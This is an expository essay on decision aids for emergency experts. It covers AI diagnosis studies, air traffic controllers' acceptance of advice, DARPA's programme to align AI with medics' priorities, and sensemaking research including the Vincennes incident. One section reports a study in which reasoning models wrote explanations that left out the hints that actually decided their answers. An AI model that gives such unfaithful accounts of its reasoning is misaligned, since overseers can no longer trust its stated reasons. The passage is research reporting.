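A 2026 study at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Boston, also looked at intermediate steps by taking 21 models through 29 standard cases in stages. According to Medical Economics, the models named the right final diagnosis more than 90% of the time when they had complete information. But more than 80% of the time, they failed to produce an adequate differential diagnosis, the list of diseases that could explain what the doctor knows so far. Mass General Brigham reports that Grok 4 and GPT-5 scored highest on the study's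 overall measure, at 78%, and Gemini 1.5 Flash scored lowest, at 64%. Newer models generally scored higher than older ones.

The poor lists of possible diagnoses look damaging because help matters most to an emergency doctor at the open-ended start of a case. But Microsoft's test also starts with very little information, and GPT-5 reached the right diagnosis in most of the hard cases. A model may therefore find the disease even if it is bad at writing the list a doctor would write. This is acceptable if the model is judged only by its results, but a doctor who wants to check its reasoning partway through a case has reason to object.

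Models can score much higher when they are graded on their stated reasons. Epocrates, a medical reference service, describes a study in *Science* in which OpenAI's o1 got full marks for its written reasoning in 78 of 80 cases, well ahead of the physicians. The preview version of o1 scored only 58.2% on the script concordance questions. Developers who tested the model only on its explanations would have concluded that it reasoned better than doctors.

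Experts may disagree about treatment decisions. *Performance of large language models in ambiguous treatment scenarios* (2026) compared language models with an expert panel on early breast cancer. The models' first choice matched the panel's 54% to 64% of the time. On questions with more than two options, agreement rose to between 77% and 89% when the top two choices were counted. Many of the apparent errors were therefore near misses that a stricter score would have counted as bad reasoning.

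### Controllers who turned down their own solutions

Air traffic controllers have rejected several earlier systems for resolving conflicts between aircraft, partly because the systems solved problems in unfamiliar ways. Brian Hilburn, Carl Westin and Clark Borst wondered whether controllers would accept a machine that solved a conflict exactly as they would. The researchers called this match strategic conformance and, because no such machine existed, simulated one.

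*Strategic Conformance* (Westin, 2017) describes the experiment. Sixteen air traffic controllers from Shannon in Ireland, three of them near the end of their training, first worked by hand through a series of two-minute scenarios, each with two aircraft on course to pass too close to each other. Two weeks later they returned and had 15 seconds to accept or reject each suggestion from what they believed was an automated adviser. Half of the suggestions were the controller's own earlier solutions, and the other half were a colleague's different but safe solutions to the same conflicts. The researchers had rotated the scenarios and renamed the entry and exit points, and none of the controllers reported recognising their own work.

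The controllers accepted 75.0% of the suggestions that repeated their own solutions and 56.6% of those that repeated a colleague's. They also responded faster to their own, in 4.9 seconds on average rather than 5.9. Matching considerably increased acceptance, but the controllers still rejected 64 of the 256 suggestions that repeated their own solutions.

Traffic level made almost as much difference. Controllers accepted 74.6% of the advice in heavy traffic and 57.0% in light traffic, perhaps because they had less time to evaluate it in heavy traffic. Acceptance is therefore poor evidence that controllers checked the advice. The experiment couldn't show whether familiar reasoning makes errors easier to catch, because every suggestion worked and the controllers knew that it would. Hesitating an extra second over a colleague's solution had no benefit here, but it might if some of the advice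 were dangerous.

Westin, Borst and Hilburn, in *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance* (2015), tried to find out why controllers had rejected replays of their own solutions. They gave 14 Swedish controllers and trainees the same conflict four times, disguised so that it would not be recognized. Their consistency depended on how much detail was compared. Ten of them solved the conflict the same way all four times by at least one definition, such as always sending the aircraft they were steering behind the other one. Far fewer always turned the same aircraft in the same direction. A replay that copied an exact turn could therefore differ from what the same controller would have done on another day.

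In the same study, nine trainees accepted 77.8% of advice based on their own style and 66.7% of other advice, a difference too small to be statistically significant in a group that size. Five experienced controllers accepted 19 of 20 suggestions, regardless of style. Some participants admitted accepting advice they disagreed with.

Later the researchers replaced the replays with machine learning. Westin, Borst and colleagues, in *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution* (2022), tested 34 controllers in Italy and Sweden, most with many years of experience. The controllers received advice in their own style, in the average style of their group, or from a program that optimised flight paths without regard to style. The personal models didn't have enough data to learn from, so the researchers had to build them by hand from each controller's six solutions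 to the same conflict.

The results varied by scenario. In one Swedish scenario, controllers agreed more with the personal and group advice than with the optimised advice. In one Italian scenario, they preferred the optimised advice, and even rated it closer to how they would have solved the conflict than the personal advice, which was modelled on their own solutions. The distance the advice left between the aircraft seems to explain part of this. Controllers differ in how much room they like to leave, and they generally responded better to optimised advice that came close to their own margin. An aid may therefore need to match an expert only on the few features the expert cares about.

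Westin and colleagues suggest using conformance to introduce a new aid, which would begin by proposing solutions in the controller's own style and shift gradually towards better ones as trust grows. Westin also warns that controllers can come to accept and trust such a system regardless of how well it performs. If its later solutions turned out to be worse, controllers would already be used to accepting what it proposed.

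### What an aid loses by copying

Experts often can't report the cues they use, as the nurses and the lieutenant showed, and sometimes they report the wrong ones. Kahneman and Klein accept that researchers cannot expect accurate explanations from decision makers and must infer the process from interviews. A developer who wants to copy a nurse's reasoning is therefore copying an interviewer's theory of it. Someone has to test that theory against results, by checking whether the proposed cues identify the babies who turned out to be infected.

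An aid that reasons exactly as an expert does also can't alert the expert to a mistake. Suppose again that the officer and the aid are each right at 90 of 100 fires. If their mistakes are independent, they will disagree at about 18 fires and both be wrong at only one. The aid will disagree with nine of the officer's ten mistakes, which gives the officer a reason to look again. If the aid reasons exactly as the officer does, it will agree with all ten. This drawback has to be weighed against the benefit of predictable failures, which the officer can anticipate only in situations where the officer already knows that the shared method is unreliable.

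Some features of expert reasoning exist because people are slow. The commander on the overpass settled on the ladder belt within a minute and had no time to look further. A program that followed the recognition-primed model would also have stopped at the ladder belt. But a computer could have examined the rope as well in the same minute, if it had a good enough model of ropes and ladder belts. There is little reason for a decision aid to copy experts' stopping rule along with their knowledge.

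Copying an expert's cues is still worthwhile, because the nurses' cues would improve almost any aid, even one that combined them in a way no nurse would recognise.

### Stated reasons that leave out the cause

A language model can give reasons for its advice in whatever terms the expert prefers, but those reasons may not be what produced the advice. Chen, Benton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, tested this with two models that write out their reasoning before they answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1. The researchers asked multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thought the answer was A. When the hint led a model to switch to the suggested answer, Claude's written reasoning mentioned the hint 25% of the time and R1's 39%.

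The accounts that left out the hint were longer on average than those that included it, so lack of space does not explain the omission. A reader would have seen a detailed argument for the answer and no sign that the hint had decided it.

Both models are old, and the rates will differ for other models and other kinds of hint. The problem also weakens some parts of the case for the reasoning standard more than others. If an aid displays "floor hotter than kitchen", the lieutenant can check the floor, and the observation is useful to him even if the program based its advice on something else. But he can't use the stated reason to predict when the program will fail. If its advice depends on the age of the house, it will go wrong where the records of that age are misleading, and he won't discover the error by checking the floor.

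### Rewarding answers or steps

When training a model, AI developers face a related choice between rewarding correct final answers and rewarding each good step, as judged by people or another model. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato et al., 2022) compared the two methods on school arithmetic problems. The models got about the same number of final answers right either way, but those trained purely on final answers more often reached a correct answer through faulty steps.

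On harder problems, judging each step also improved the final answers. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman and colleagues (2023) had one model generate many solutions to competition mathematics problems and trained two others to choose the best. The model trained on people's ratings of each step chose a correct solution for 78.2% of the problems, compared with 72.4% for the model trained on final answers.

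Mathematics suits step-by-step grading because anyone with the training can tell whether a step is valid. When a fire officer concludes from a quiet room that the fire must be somewhere else, no rule settles whether that step is valid, so a grader would have to rely on another officer's opinion or wait to see where the fire was.

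## Matching one expert's priorities when there is no right answer

In some emergencies, knowing the outcome doesn't settle who was right. Suppose two soldiers are bleeding badly after a crash and there is only enough blood for one. One skilled medic would give it to the soldier already on the stretcher, and another would give it to the soldier who was hurt pulling people from the wreck. Either way, one soldier lives and the other dies, and no clinical trial could show which medic chose correctly.

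The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, set up a programme called In the Moment to build decision aids for such cases. When announcing it, DARPA (2022) noted that two experienced leaders in the same battlefield situation may make different tactical decisions. In Defence Connect's *DARPA assesses algorithmic decision-making for defence operations*, Matt Turek, who managed the programme at the time, explains that this makes an aid hard to test because developers normally compare an AI system's answers with answers that people agree on, and here people don't agree.

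The programme therefore tries to match an aid to a particular person. DARPA's *HR0011SB20254-10 Predictive Architectures for Decision-Making (PPADM) Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) states the hypothesis that people will more willingly delegate difficult decisions to an AI that they can align with themselves. Turek (2024), in *DARPA’s In the Moment (ITM) Program*, defines trust as this willingness to delegate. The researchers align the AI on attributes, which are things other than skill and knowledge that shape an expert's decisions, such as values or how much information the expert wants before acting.

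This version of the reasoning standard covers only an expert's priorities, not the cues they use or the steps they follow. The aid may assess wounds differently from any medic, as long as it ranks the patients in the same order as the medic it is meant to match.

However, some apparent disagreements about priorities are partly about facts. Hu, Ray and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers*, describe a medic who has six casualties and an inexperienced assistant. If they treat everyone together, each patient has a moderate chance of survival. If the medic takes three patients and leaves three to the assistant, the medic's patients have a high chance and the assistant's a low one. Suppose these chances are 50%, 90% and 10%. Both plans save three people on average, but the number of survivors varies less if they split the patients, and the researchers label that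 choice risk-averse. If the moderate chance is really 60%, treating everyone together saves 3.6 people on average instead of 3. A medic who splits the patients may be cautious or may have underestimated the assistant, and in the second case an aid that copies the choice would copy the error.

### Measuring a medic's priorities

McVay, de Visser and colleagues, in *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, report the programme's main results with military medics. They use four attributes:

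- Merit focus is how far a medic ranks patients by their moral responsibility for the situation.
- Affiliation focus is how far a medic favours patients connected with his or her own military unit.
- Personal safety is how far a medic puts his or her own safety first when there may be danger.
- Search or stay is how far a medic prefers looking for more casualties to treating the current ones.

Researchers infer a medic's priorities from answers to short scenarios called probes. In one of Hu and colleagues' scenarios, an ambulance crew has just loaded an armed robber when they learn that the clerk he shot is still inside the shop, in equally serious condition. The ambulance can take only one patient. The researchers count taking the robber as a sign of "continuing care", an earlier attribute similar to "search or stay". But a medic might also take the robber because unloading him wastes time,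 or because the medic refuses to judge patients by what they have done.

One answer can't separate these motives, so a reliable profile needs many probes. SoarTech, one of the programme's contractors, estimated that it needed 30 to 50 per person for each scenario. *Modeling Human Decision Attributes to Enhance AI Trustworthiness* (Cohn, Bixler and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company used fewer and smoothed the answers into a probability distribution. The distribution keeps some information that an average loses, such as whether a medic who usually tries to save the most lives sometimes chooses differently. When the researchers used a single number instead, most alignment scores were between 0.3 and 0.5 out of 1, even for AI decisions they had written to match the target perfectly.

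SoarTech's alignment score compares the medic's distribution, P, with the AI's, Q. It uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

JSD(P, Q) = ½·KL(P‖M) + ½·KL(Q‖M)

M is the average of the two distributions. KL(P‖M) is the sum of P·log₂(P/M) over all possible answers, and it measures how poorly M describes P. The divergence is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they have no answers in common. Suppose there are two possible answers and, 80% of the time, a medic picks the one that saves more lives. The divergence is 0.11 from an AI that always picks that answer, 0.28 from one that picks it 20% of the time, and 0.61 from one that never does.

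A low divergence doesn't guarantee agreement about any particular patient. If the medic favours the larger group of patients in five of ten cases and the AI favours it in the other five, their divergence is 0, even though they disagree in all ten.

DARPA doesn't consider the list of attributes settled. In its *SBIR*, a 2025 call for proposals from small businesses, it still asked researchers to validate the hypothesis that such attributes can be identified and measured.

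### Setting a language model to a profile

The software company Kitware builds some of the programme's decision makers from language models. Hu and colleagues' first version put the attribute into the model's instructions, with a definition and a description of how people who are high or low on it behave. They tested this version on 62 triage scenarios that covered six attributes and were written by cognitive scientists.

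They then added a voting step. To set a model to high fairness, they had it answer five times under high-fairness instructions and five times under low-fairness instructions. An option gained a vote each time the model chose it under high-fairness instructions and lost one each time the model chose it under low-fairness instructions. Suppose the model picks option A three times and B twice under high-fairness instructions, but picks A all five times under low-fairness instructions. A scores −2 and B scores +2, so B wins. The subtraction corrects for the model's tendency to pick A regardless of its instructions.

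The percentages here show how often a model's choice matched the scenario author's label of high or low on the attribute. With no target, Llama 2 13B, the best of the models tested, matched the high and low labels about equally often, at roughly 50% each. Instructions alone raised this to 79.6% for high targets and 76.1% for low ones, and adding voting raised it to 83.0% and 86.4%. Another model, Falcon 7B, gained almost nothing from either technique.

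In Kitware's newer method, the language model only scores the options and a formula picks one, whereas earlier the model made the choice itself. Adams, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Steerable Pluralism*, found that models followed instructions less well when the target was low on every attribute, because their training favours answers high on morals and helpfulness.

The model handles one attribute at a time. It receives a definition, the scenario, all the options and five similar scenarios with their scores. For each option it writes a short reason and then a score from 0 to 1. In the more accurate version of the method, it does this five times and the program averages the scores. The program then measures how far each option's scores (s) are from the target profile (t) and chooses the closest:

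distance = √[(s₁ − t₁)² + (s₂ − t₂)² + …]

In a hypothetical road accident, two soldiers are equally badly wounded. One is the driver, who was speeding and belongs to the medic's own unit. The other, from a different unit, was standing at the roadside. Medic A has a merit focus of 0.3 and an affiliation focus of 0.8, while medic B has a merit focus of 0.8 and an affiliation focus of 0.3.

| Option | Merit score | Affiliation score | Distance from medic A | Distance from medic B |
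|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat the driver first | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.22 | 0.92 |
| Treat the bystander first | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.85 | 0.14 |

The program selects the driver for treatment first when it uses medic A's profile, and the bystander when it uses medic B's. A medic can inspect every number used to make the choice, and the program can switch to another medic's profile without running the language model again.

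The formula is cruder than the judgement of the medic it represents. If merit were the only attribute, a medic with a target of 0.6 might favour the blameless patient in most cases but not all, whereas the program, given the scores in the table, would favour that patient every time. The formula also counts only the attributes in the profile. If the bystander had nothing worse than a broken wrist, the program would still rank him first for medic B unless the language model changed its scores.

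Adams and colleagues tested the method on moral questions from Reddit and on ratings of chatbot answers. With a 70-billion-parameter model, it made the right choice 58.9% of the time on the first set and 68.4% on the second, compared with about 50% for random picking. That is better than the alternatives they tried, but still a lot of mismatches for a system meant to stand in for a particular person. The results look better in triage, where McVay and colleagues report that aligned systems came significantly closer to their targets than an unaligned baseline on all four attributes, and also when the targets were the profiles of real participants.

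### Do medics trust an aid that shares their priorities?

In the first trials, Cohn and colleagues had 32 medics, emergency physicians, nurses and paramedics judge decision makers that differed in how they weighed the number of lives saved and the patients' later quality of life. Contrary to expectation, alignment did not significantly predict trust for either attribute. The researchers then made the scenarios clearer, added a severity score for each injury, and showed participants the options the decision maker had rejected. After these changes, alignment predicted trust for the number of lives saved but not for quality of life.

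They then developed a new way to estimate the profiles and applied it to the same data, and this time alignment predicted trust for both attributes. The new method may well be better, but because they developed it after the old one gave a disappointing result, a new trial would be more convincing.

McVay and colleagues, using different attributes, measured whether people trust an AI more when its priorities match their own. They recruited 75 people from the Virginia Air National Guard and the Army's 25th Infantry Division, most of them combat medics, and report results for 64. Participants first completed an assessment of the attributes. They then saw decisions by an AI set to a similar profile, an AI set to a very different one and an unaligned baseline, and said how much they trusted each. The correlation between alignment and trust was 0.22 when the AI matched one attribute and 0.23 when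 it matched several.

Both correlations are statistically significant but small. Squaring them shows that alignment accounts for about 5% of the variation in trust. Yet when participants had to choose between the aligned system and the baseline, they chose the aligned one 85% of the time. These results are compatible because people use rating scales differently. A medic who gives every decision maker four out of five weakens the correlation, but may still slightly prefer the aligned system and choose it when made to pick one.

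According to Kitware's *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action*, the programme aimed to raise the preference for aligned systems over baseline systems from 60% to 85%, so the 85% result meets the target. Kitware's *Building AI That Humans Can Trust* (2026) describes the same target as the proportion of human decisions that people delegate to AI, which is a much stronger claim. The 85% figure doesn't measure delegation, because a medic who would rather keep every decision still had to pick one of the two systems. The baseline was an ordinary language model, not a colleague or a standard triage protocol.

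A pilot study suggests that expertise has little to do with the effect of agreement on trust. In *AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments*, Smith, Bedoya and colleagues (2025) gave triage scenarios to 263 civilians with no medical training, who then rated a decision maker that had made either the same choice as they had or the opposite one in a similar case. Alignment correlated with trust at 0.15 among the 218 people recruited through Reddit and at 0.22 among the 45 recruited through Amazon's marketplace for online tasks. These people had little basis for judging the quality of the medicine, but agreement affected their trust about as much as it affected the medics'. Air traffic controllers likewise accepted more advice when it repeated their own solutions.

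### From the desk to virtual reality

A profile from a desk exercise is useful only if it predicts what the medic does under pressure. McVay and colleagues checked this in virtual reality, where medics could move around and treat casualties in any order. The desk assessment predicted the order in which medics treated patients, their evacuation decisions, the triage tags they assigned, how close they stayed to patients and how they reacted to a threat. This is good evidence that the attributes describe more than how medics tend to answer questionnaires, although the researchers don't say how large the effects were. The study also couldn't show what a medic does when a friend is dying, because the casualties were virtual.

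Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) ran similar trials in October 2025 at Merville Barracks in Colchester and at Brize Norton in Oxfordshire. Dstl's *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield* explains that the researchers measured merit focus, affiliation focus and the weight participants gave to the number and quality of lives saved. Participants worked through desktop scenarios and then virtual reality. They reviewed the decisions of a supposed lead medic, whose priorities either matched their own or didn't, and said whether they would delegate to that medic. The researchers told them afterwards that the medic was an AI. Dstl's account, published in March 2026, gives no results.

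Not telling participants whether a decision-maker is an AI lets researchers study the effect of shared priorities separately from attitudes to AI. SoarTech's participants also didn't know whether they were judging a person or a program, but a medic in the field would know. Smith and colleagues cite one study in which people preferred humans for life-and-death decisions, and another in which people delegated more readily to an AI. The blinded trials can't show which reaction would be more common among medics, or whether it would outweigh the small effect McVay and colleagues measured.

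### Cyber defence

DARPA originally planned two phases of increasing complexity. The first would look at triage in small military units, according to DARPA's *Developing Trustworthy AI to Inform Decisions When Every Moment Counts* (2023). The second phase began in April 2025 and also covers cyber defence. Kitware describes the second phase's aim as delegation with no person overseeing the individual decisions.

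When a program defending a computer network restores an infected server from a clean copy, it protects the data but interrupts the service for users. Mujtaba, Ravichandran and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment of Autonomous Cyber Defense Agents via Adaptive Policy Shaping*, started with a defence program trained to maximise a single score. They wanted an operator to be able to shift its priorities towards keeping data secret, preventing tampering or keeping services running, without retraining it.

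Their method mixes two sets of probabilities for the defender's next action:

π = (1 − α)·π_RL + α·π_align

The trained defender supplies π_RL, and π_align favours actions that serve the operator's priority. A weight α between 0 and 1 sets how much that priority counts. If π_RL gives restoring a server a probability of 0.2, π_align gives it 0.9 and α is 0.5, the combined defender restores the server with probability 0.55. In an adaptive version, the program switches between the two sets as the attack develops.

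The method worked in simulated networks of 16 to 61 machines, while building the priorities into the training failed on the larger ones. Matching the operator's priorities more closely lowered the original score, and each further step lowered it by more than the one before. The researchers had deliberately created this conflict by leaving the servers that mattered most to the operator out of that score.

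In the simulation, unlike in triage, the operator states the priorities, so nobody has to infer them from probes, and the simulation records which servers the attacker damaged. Researchers can therefore judge the defender by its results. This is partly possible in triage too. If a medical service decided how to weigh the number of survivors against their quality of life, researchers could use its records to see which aid did best by that measure.

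### Sharing priorities and being right

A medic could trust an aid that shares his or her priorities but is bad at judging wounds. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* argues that rational delegation depends on how well an AI's values match the person's, how accurate its beliefs are, and which actions are open to it. Trusting an AI whatever the problem would require near-perfect alignment and complete confidence in its beliefs. For a particular job, an aid with slightly different priorities might be preferable if it were much better at spotting internal bleeding. The In the Moment alignment score doesn't measure that ability.

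DARPA says the programme concerns difficult decisions on which experts often disagree, not tasks with a clear right or wrong answer. This scope is reasonable if somebody else tests the aid's medical competence first. But a single triage decision usually involves both value judgements and medical facts. For example, whether to treat three moderately wounded soldiers before one critically wounded soldier depends on how the medic values their lives and on who is likely to survive without immediate help.

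The programme's researchers also argue that people will sometimes have to delegate decisions. Smith and colleagues point to the 2017 shooting in Las Vegas, after which one hospital received more than 200 patients with gunshot wounds. They say that some decisions must be made in seconds, and that waiting for a person to approve each one would cause unacceptable delay. This is a good reason to want fast, competent help, but a weaker one for matching that help to each doctor, because delayed treatment harms patients whatever the doctor's priorities.

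Dstl suggests that an experienced medic's principles could guide other practitioners so that they can treat larger groups more quickly. The aid would then imitate someone other than the person relying on it. The trials show that medics tend to trust decision makers who resemble them, but not that a novice would trust an aid with an expert's priorities, or would be wrong to distrust it.

### Merit, affiliation and medical need

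The most serious ethical objection is to the attributes themselves. The First Geneva Convention allows a medic to treat one wounded soldier before another only for urgent medical reasons. Hu and colleagues defined fairness as valuing no patient more because of group membership, identity or prior actions. By that definition, a medic who scores high on affiliation focus or merit focus is unfair, and so is an aid that closely matches this medic.

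*ALIGN*, another Kitware paper (Ravichandran, Joy and colleagues, 2025), demonstrates this with a case in which a car has hit a thief and a person who tried to stop the theft. The thief has the more serious injuries, so an unaligned language model treated the thief first. When the same model was set to reward moral merit, it followed that target exactly by treating the other person first, and its output described this person as having more "moral merit".

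One reply is to use such attributes only to break ties. Dstl describes affiliation focus as a preference between patients with comparable injuries, where medical need doesn't settle the order anyway. The distance formula alone doesn't enforce this limit, but a developer could do so by ranking patients by need first and consulting the profile only when their needs are about equal.

Cohn and colleagues recommend something similar. They warn that an aid matched to a medic who cares strongly about quality of life might give severely disabled patients lower priority and depart from accepted standards of care. They want these systems to complement established medical doctrine without overriding it, and developers to consider ethics from the start and keep decisions traceable. These limits are sensible, but they make it matter less whose priorities the aid has, because doctrine settles more of the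 cases.

A better argument for the programme is that an aid has priorities even when nobody has chosen a profile for it. Adams and colleagues found that unaligned models leaned towards some values because of their training. A medic who uses such a model adopts its leanings, probably without knowing what they are. If the profile were explicit, the medic could read it and object to it.

This is a good argument for making priorities explicit, but they don't have to be the medic's own. A medical service could set one profile for all its aids, so that a patient's place in the queue didn't depend on which medic arrived. Matching an individual's priorities is easier to defend when that individual is the patient. McVay and colleagues suggest that an aid could act as a patient's advocate, bringing the patient's own priorities for life and treatment into medical decisions.

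## The case for supporting the expert's own sensemaking

A medic has to work out who is badly hurt before deciding whom to treat first. Gary Klein and others who favour the sensemaking standard believe that in an emergency, understanding the situation is usually harder than choosing what to do. The lieutenant in the house fire stayed as long as he did because he thought he was fighting a kitchen fire. Anybody who knew that the fire was under the floor would have left at once. An aid that only gave him an answer would have helped with a choice he could have made alone once he understood the fire, and would not have corrected his mistaken view of it.

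Research on naval officers supports part of this. Morrison, Kelly and colleagues (1996), in *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system*, cite an analysis of how commanding officers and their tactical action officers, who direct a warship's weapons, handle contacts. In 94% of cases, the officers chose an action by recognising which standard tactic applied under the rules of engagement, so the action mostly followed once they knew what they were facing.

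But the officers usually relied on recognition to work out what they were facing, too. In 87% of the exchanges about the situation, they matched events to something familiar, and in only 12% did they build a new story to explain what they saw. The argument for helping experts understand a situation therefore depends on the minority of situations that resemble nothing the expert knows or that look familiar but are actually something else.

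### Data and frames

Klein introduced the data/frame theory of sensemaking with Brian Moon and Robert Hoffman in 2006, according to Gary Klein's *Data-Frame Theory*. He and other colleagues gave a fuller account in a 2007 book chapter. A frame is an explanation that relates things to one another. Matuschak's notes on the chapter, *Klein et al*, give stories, maps, scripts and plans as examples. The lieutenant's frame was a story about a small kitchen fire.

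A frame starts from at most three or four facts, which Klein calls anchors. Commoncog's *How Experts Sensemake* reprints the chapter's account of an army captain trying to explain why two helicopters had collided on a night exercise. At first he knew only that it was dark, so he supposed that a pilot wearing night-vision goggles had drifted off course. Then he heard about bad weather and blamed the clouds. Next he learned that the aircraft had been flying below the clouds and that the rear one had a heavy load slung beneath it, so he thought it might not have been able to slow down in time. But he didn't understand why the least agile helicopter was at the back.

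The captain finally learned that the wind had shifted, so the group had switched to an approach with a U-turn that nobody had rehearsed. That put the loaded helicopter behind the others, and it hit the leader in the turn. The captain then stopped investigating because no important fact remained unexplained.

Once someone has a frame, it directs their attention. In another case from the chapter, a Marine sergeant watching the desert saw an enemy tank take cover and reported one tank. A brigadier general looking at the same desert knew that tanks seldom operate alone, so he searched the places from which a second tank could protect the first, and found one. He continued this way until he had located a whole tank company and its camouflaged supply post. The sergeant could have seen all of this, but his frame gave him no reason to look for it.

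Sooner or later the expert notices something that doesn't fit the frame, and can then explain it away, question the frame, or replace the frame. A nurse in a neonatal unit did all three in one afternoon. A premature baby who had been doing well lay limp in her mother's arms, though the monitors showed nothing wrong. The nurse noticed this was out of character and began to doubt that the baby was fine. When she found undigested milk in the baby's stomach, she thought the feed might not have settled because the mother had been holding the baby. Over the next hour the baby turned grey and her breathing stopped more often. By the time laboratory tests confirmed an infection, the nurse already knew the baby was in trouble.

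In *FOCUS*, a report for the US Army, Sieck, Klein and colleagues (2007) divide sensemaking into six activities. People seek a frame, elaborate it, question it, preserve it against facts that don't fit, compare it with a rival, or reframe. They found that novices and experts did these things in much the same way. Experts knew more about cause and effect in their field, so they saw more connections and had more precise expectations. Most of the experts' advantage seems to lie in what they know, which is a problem for anyone hoping to build an aid that teaches experts' thinking habits.

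### Committing early

Klein and his colleagues claim that experts commit to a frame quickly and soon notice when it is wrong, because it gives them definite expectations. This contradicts the common advice to avoid mistakes by keeping an open mind and delaying forming a view. Someone who has no idea what kind of fire they are facing has no reason to find a quiet room surprising. According to Commoncog, the 2007 chapter presents the claim as falsifiable, and a single expert who did well in a real setting by keeping an open mind would be enough to disprove it.

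An early frame also shapes the search for evidence, which is a risk when the frame is wrong. Klein and colleagues acknowledge this, citing a study of intelligence analysts. Those who happened to read misleading articles first often went wrong afterward, because what they had read guided their later searches. Psychologists in Kahneman's tradition would call this confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. Klein's group replies that people need a frame to search at all. That is a fair reply to the charge that experts are irrational, but it doesn't help an analyst who has read a misleading article first.

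Sieck and colleagues tested the claim and got mixed results. They gave people reports about an Afghan governor who had been meeting enemies of the United States. In the real case, most American staff also thought he was an enemy, and they needed about two months to accept that he was trying to improve relations between local groups. Participants with field experience considered an average of 1.41 explanations, compared with 0.78 for trained novices. Of those with field experience, 59% said they should suspend judgement and find out more, compared with 57% of the novices and 30% of laypeople. These results don't look like early commitment, but across the experiments, people with more experience also tended to be more confident in their understanding.

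Experts may commit firmly to a view and still keep asking questions. It may also matter that participants had no time pressure when they read about a governor, while a fire officer has to act on some view of the fire within seconds. Either way, the evidence is too limited to justify designing an aid on the assumption that good experts never keep an open mind.

The same report has a clearer finding about the questions people ask. In a second scenario, based on events in Kosovo, American forces gradually withdrew the armoured vehicles that escorted a bus carrying Serb college students, and the number of riders fell from at least 60 a day to 10. Participants had to say what was going on. Among those with field experience, 23% wanted to know why the students had stopped riding, compared with 4% of trained novices, and 23% asked whether somebody else was making the decision, compared with 9%.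 The students' mothers were keeping them at home. Hardly anyone guessed this, so the experienced participants' advantage lay in noticing which of their assumptions to doubt, not in recalling the answer. A program could prompt a less experienced officer to ask the same two questions.

Klein and colleagues also suggest that an aid keep a record of the expert's anchors, including facts that the expert considered and set aside. When a frame breaks down, the expert can review this short list to see whether the same facts support a different explanation. They warn against simply supplying more data, because they found that too much data makes analysts perform worse.

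### The *Vincennes* and the Navy's display

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats when the plane took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used. The crew mistook it for an F-14 fighter. It kept approaching and didn't answer their warnings, and they fired on it about seven minutes after take-off.

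The crew framed the situation as an attack, and each of their anchors for that frame was reasonable. The ship was already in a battle, the airport was partly military, and the pilot was not replying. The airliner's steady climb, which the ship's own system recorded, should have made them reject that frame, but members of the crew reported that the airliner was descending towards them.

A year earlier, the crew of the frigate USS *Stark* had made the opposite mistake. They did not defend the ship against an Iraqi jet, which hit it with two missiles and killed 37 sailors. Hutchins, Morrison and Kelly, in *Principles For Aiding Complex Military Decision Making*, connect both incidents with the Navy's decision to start a research programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress, or TADMUS. The Navy needed crews to tell the two situations apart. An aid that only made them quicker to fire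 might have saved the *Stark*, but it would not have protected the airliner.

In the programme's early simulations, experienced officers could easily lose track of what was happening. They confused contact 7003 with contact 7033 and remembered an aircraft as descending when it was climbing, the same error as on the *Vincennes*. Some decided early that a contact was a threat and held to that view regardless of later information.

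The researchers then built a display to relieve officers' memories and make contrary evidence hard to miss. Its upper half, meant for quick decisions, plotted where a contact had been, how high it was flying, and whether it or the ship was close enough to fire on the other. An arrow showed whether the contact was climbing or descending, which officers using the existing equipment had to work out for themselves. A separate chart listed the actions the ship's orders required, with the earliest and latest point at which each would be effective.

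The Basis for Assessment panel, in the lower half of the display, dealt with ambiguous contacts. An officer could select a reading of the contact, such as "threat" or "non-threat", and see the evidence for and against it and the assumptions it required. To regard an aircraft as a threat, for example, the officer might have to assume that it was carrying a weapon. Seeing that assumption in writing might prompt the officer to send a friendly aircraft to look. *Decision Support for Tactical Decision Making Under Stress*, by Hutchins, Kelly and Morrison, explains that the panel was meant to stop officers from deciding on only some of the evidence. The display also gave its own assessment of each contact, so it did more than present information.

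Eight expert teams tried an early version in a simulator. Each team went through four peacekeeping scenarios with many ambiguous contacts, two with its usual equipment alone and two with the new display added. At set points the researchers asked which contacts mattered most and compared the answers with those of five independent experts. With the display, teams named significantly more of the critical contacts early and midway through a scenario. By the end there was no difference, perhaps because the dangerous contacts had become obvious. Teams with the display also took significantly more of the required defensive actions in time, and they spent less of their time passing basic sensor readings to one another.

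These results are encouraging, but they address the problem on the *Stark*, which lacked a timely defence, better than the one on the *Vincennes*. Morrison and colleagues don't report how often teams fired on friendly or neutral aircraft, although the officers thought the evidence panel would help prevent this. Teams issued about as many warnings with the display as without it, so it at least doesn't seem to have made them more aggressive in general.

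The test also did not show that laying out evidence for and against produced the gains. The researchers lacked the resources to test the panels separately, and the officers looked mostly at the upper half of the screen, so the gains may have come largely from the plots and the altitude arrow. Another panel, taken directly from research on how experts decide, compared each contact with the typical features of a threat to support the pattern matching that officers do naturally. The officers disliked it and didn't use it as intended, so the designers dropped it.

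### Reasoning forward and backward

Human factors researchers had already distinguished command displays, which tell the user what to do, from status displays, which show what is happening. Hutchins and colleagues cite experiments in which people understood a system better with a status display. With a command display, the user has to work backward from the action to a situation that would justify it. An officer told to "engage" would still want to review the reasons before firing on an aircraft.

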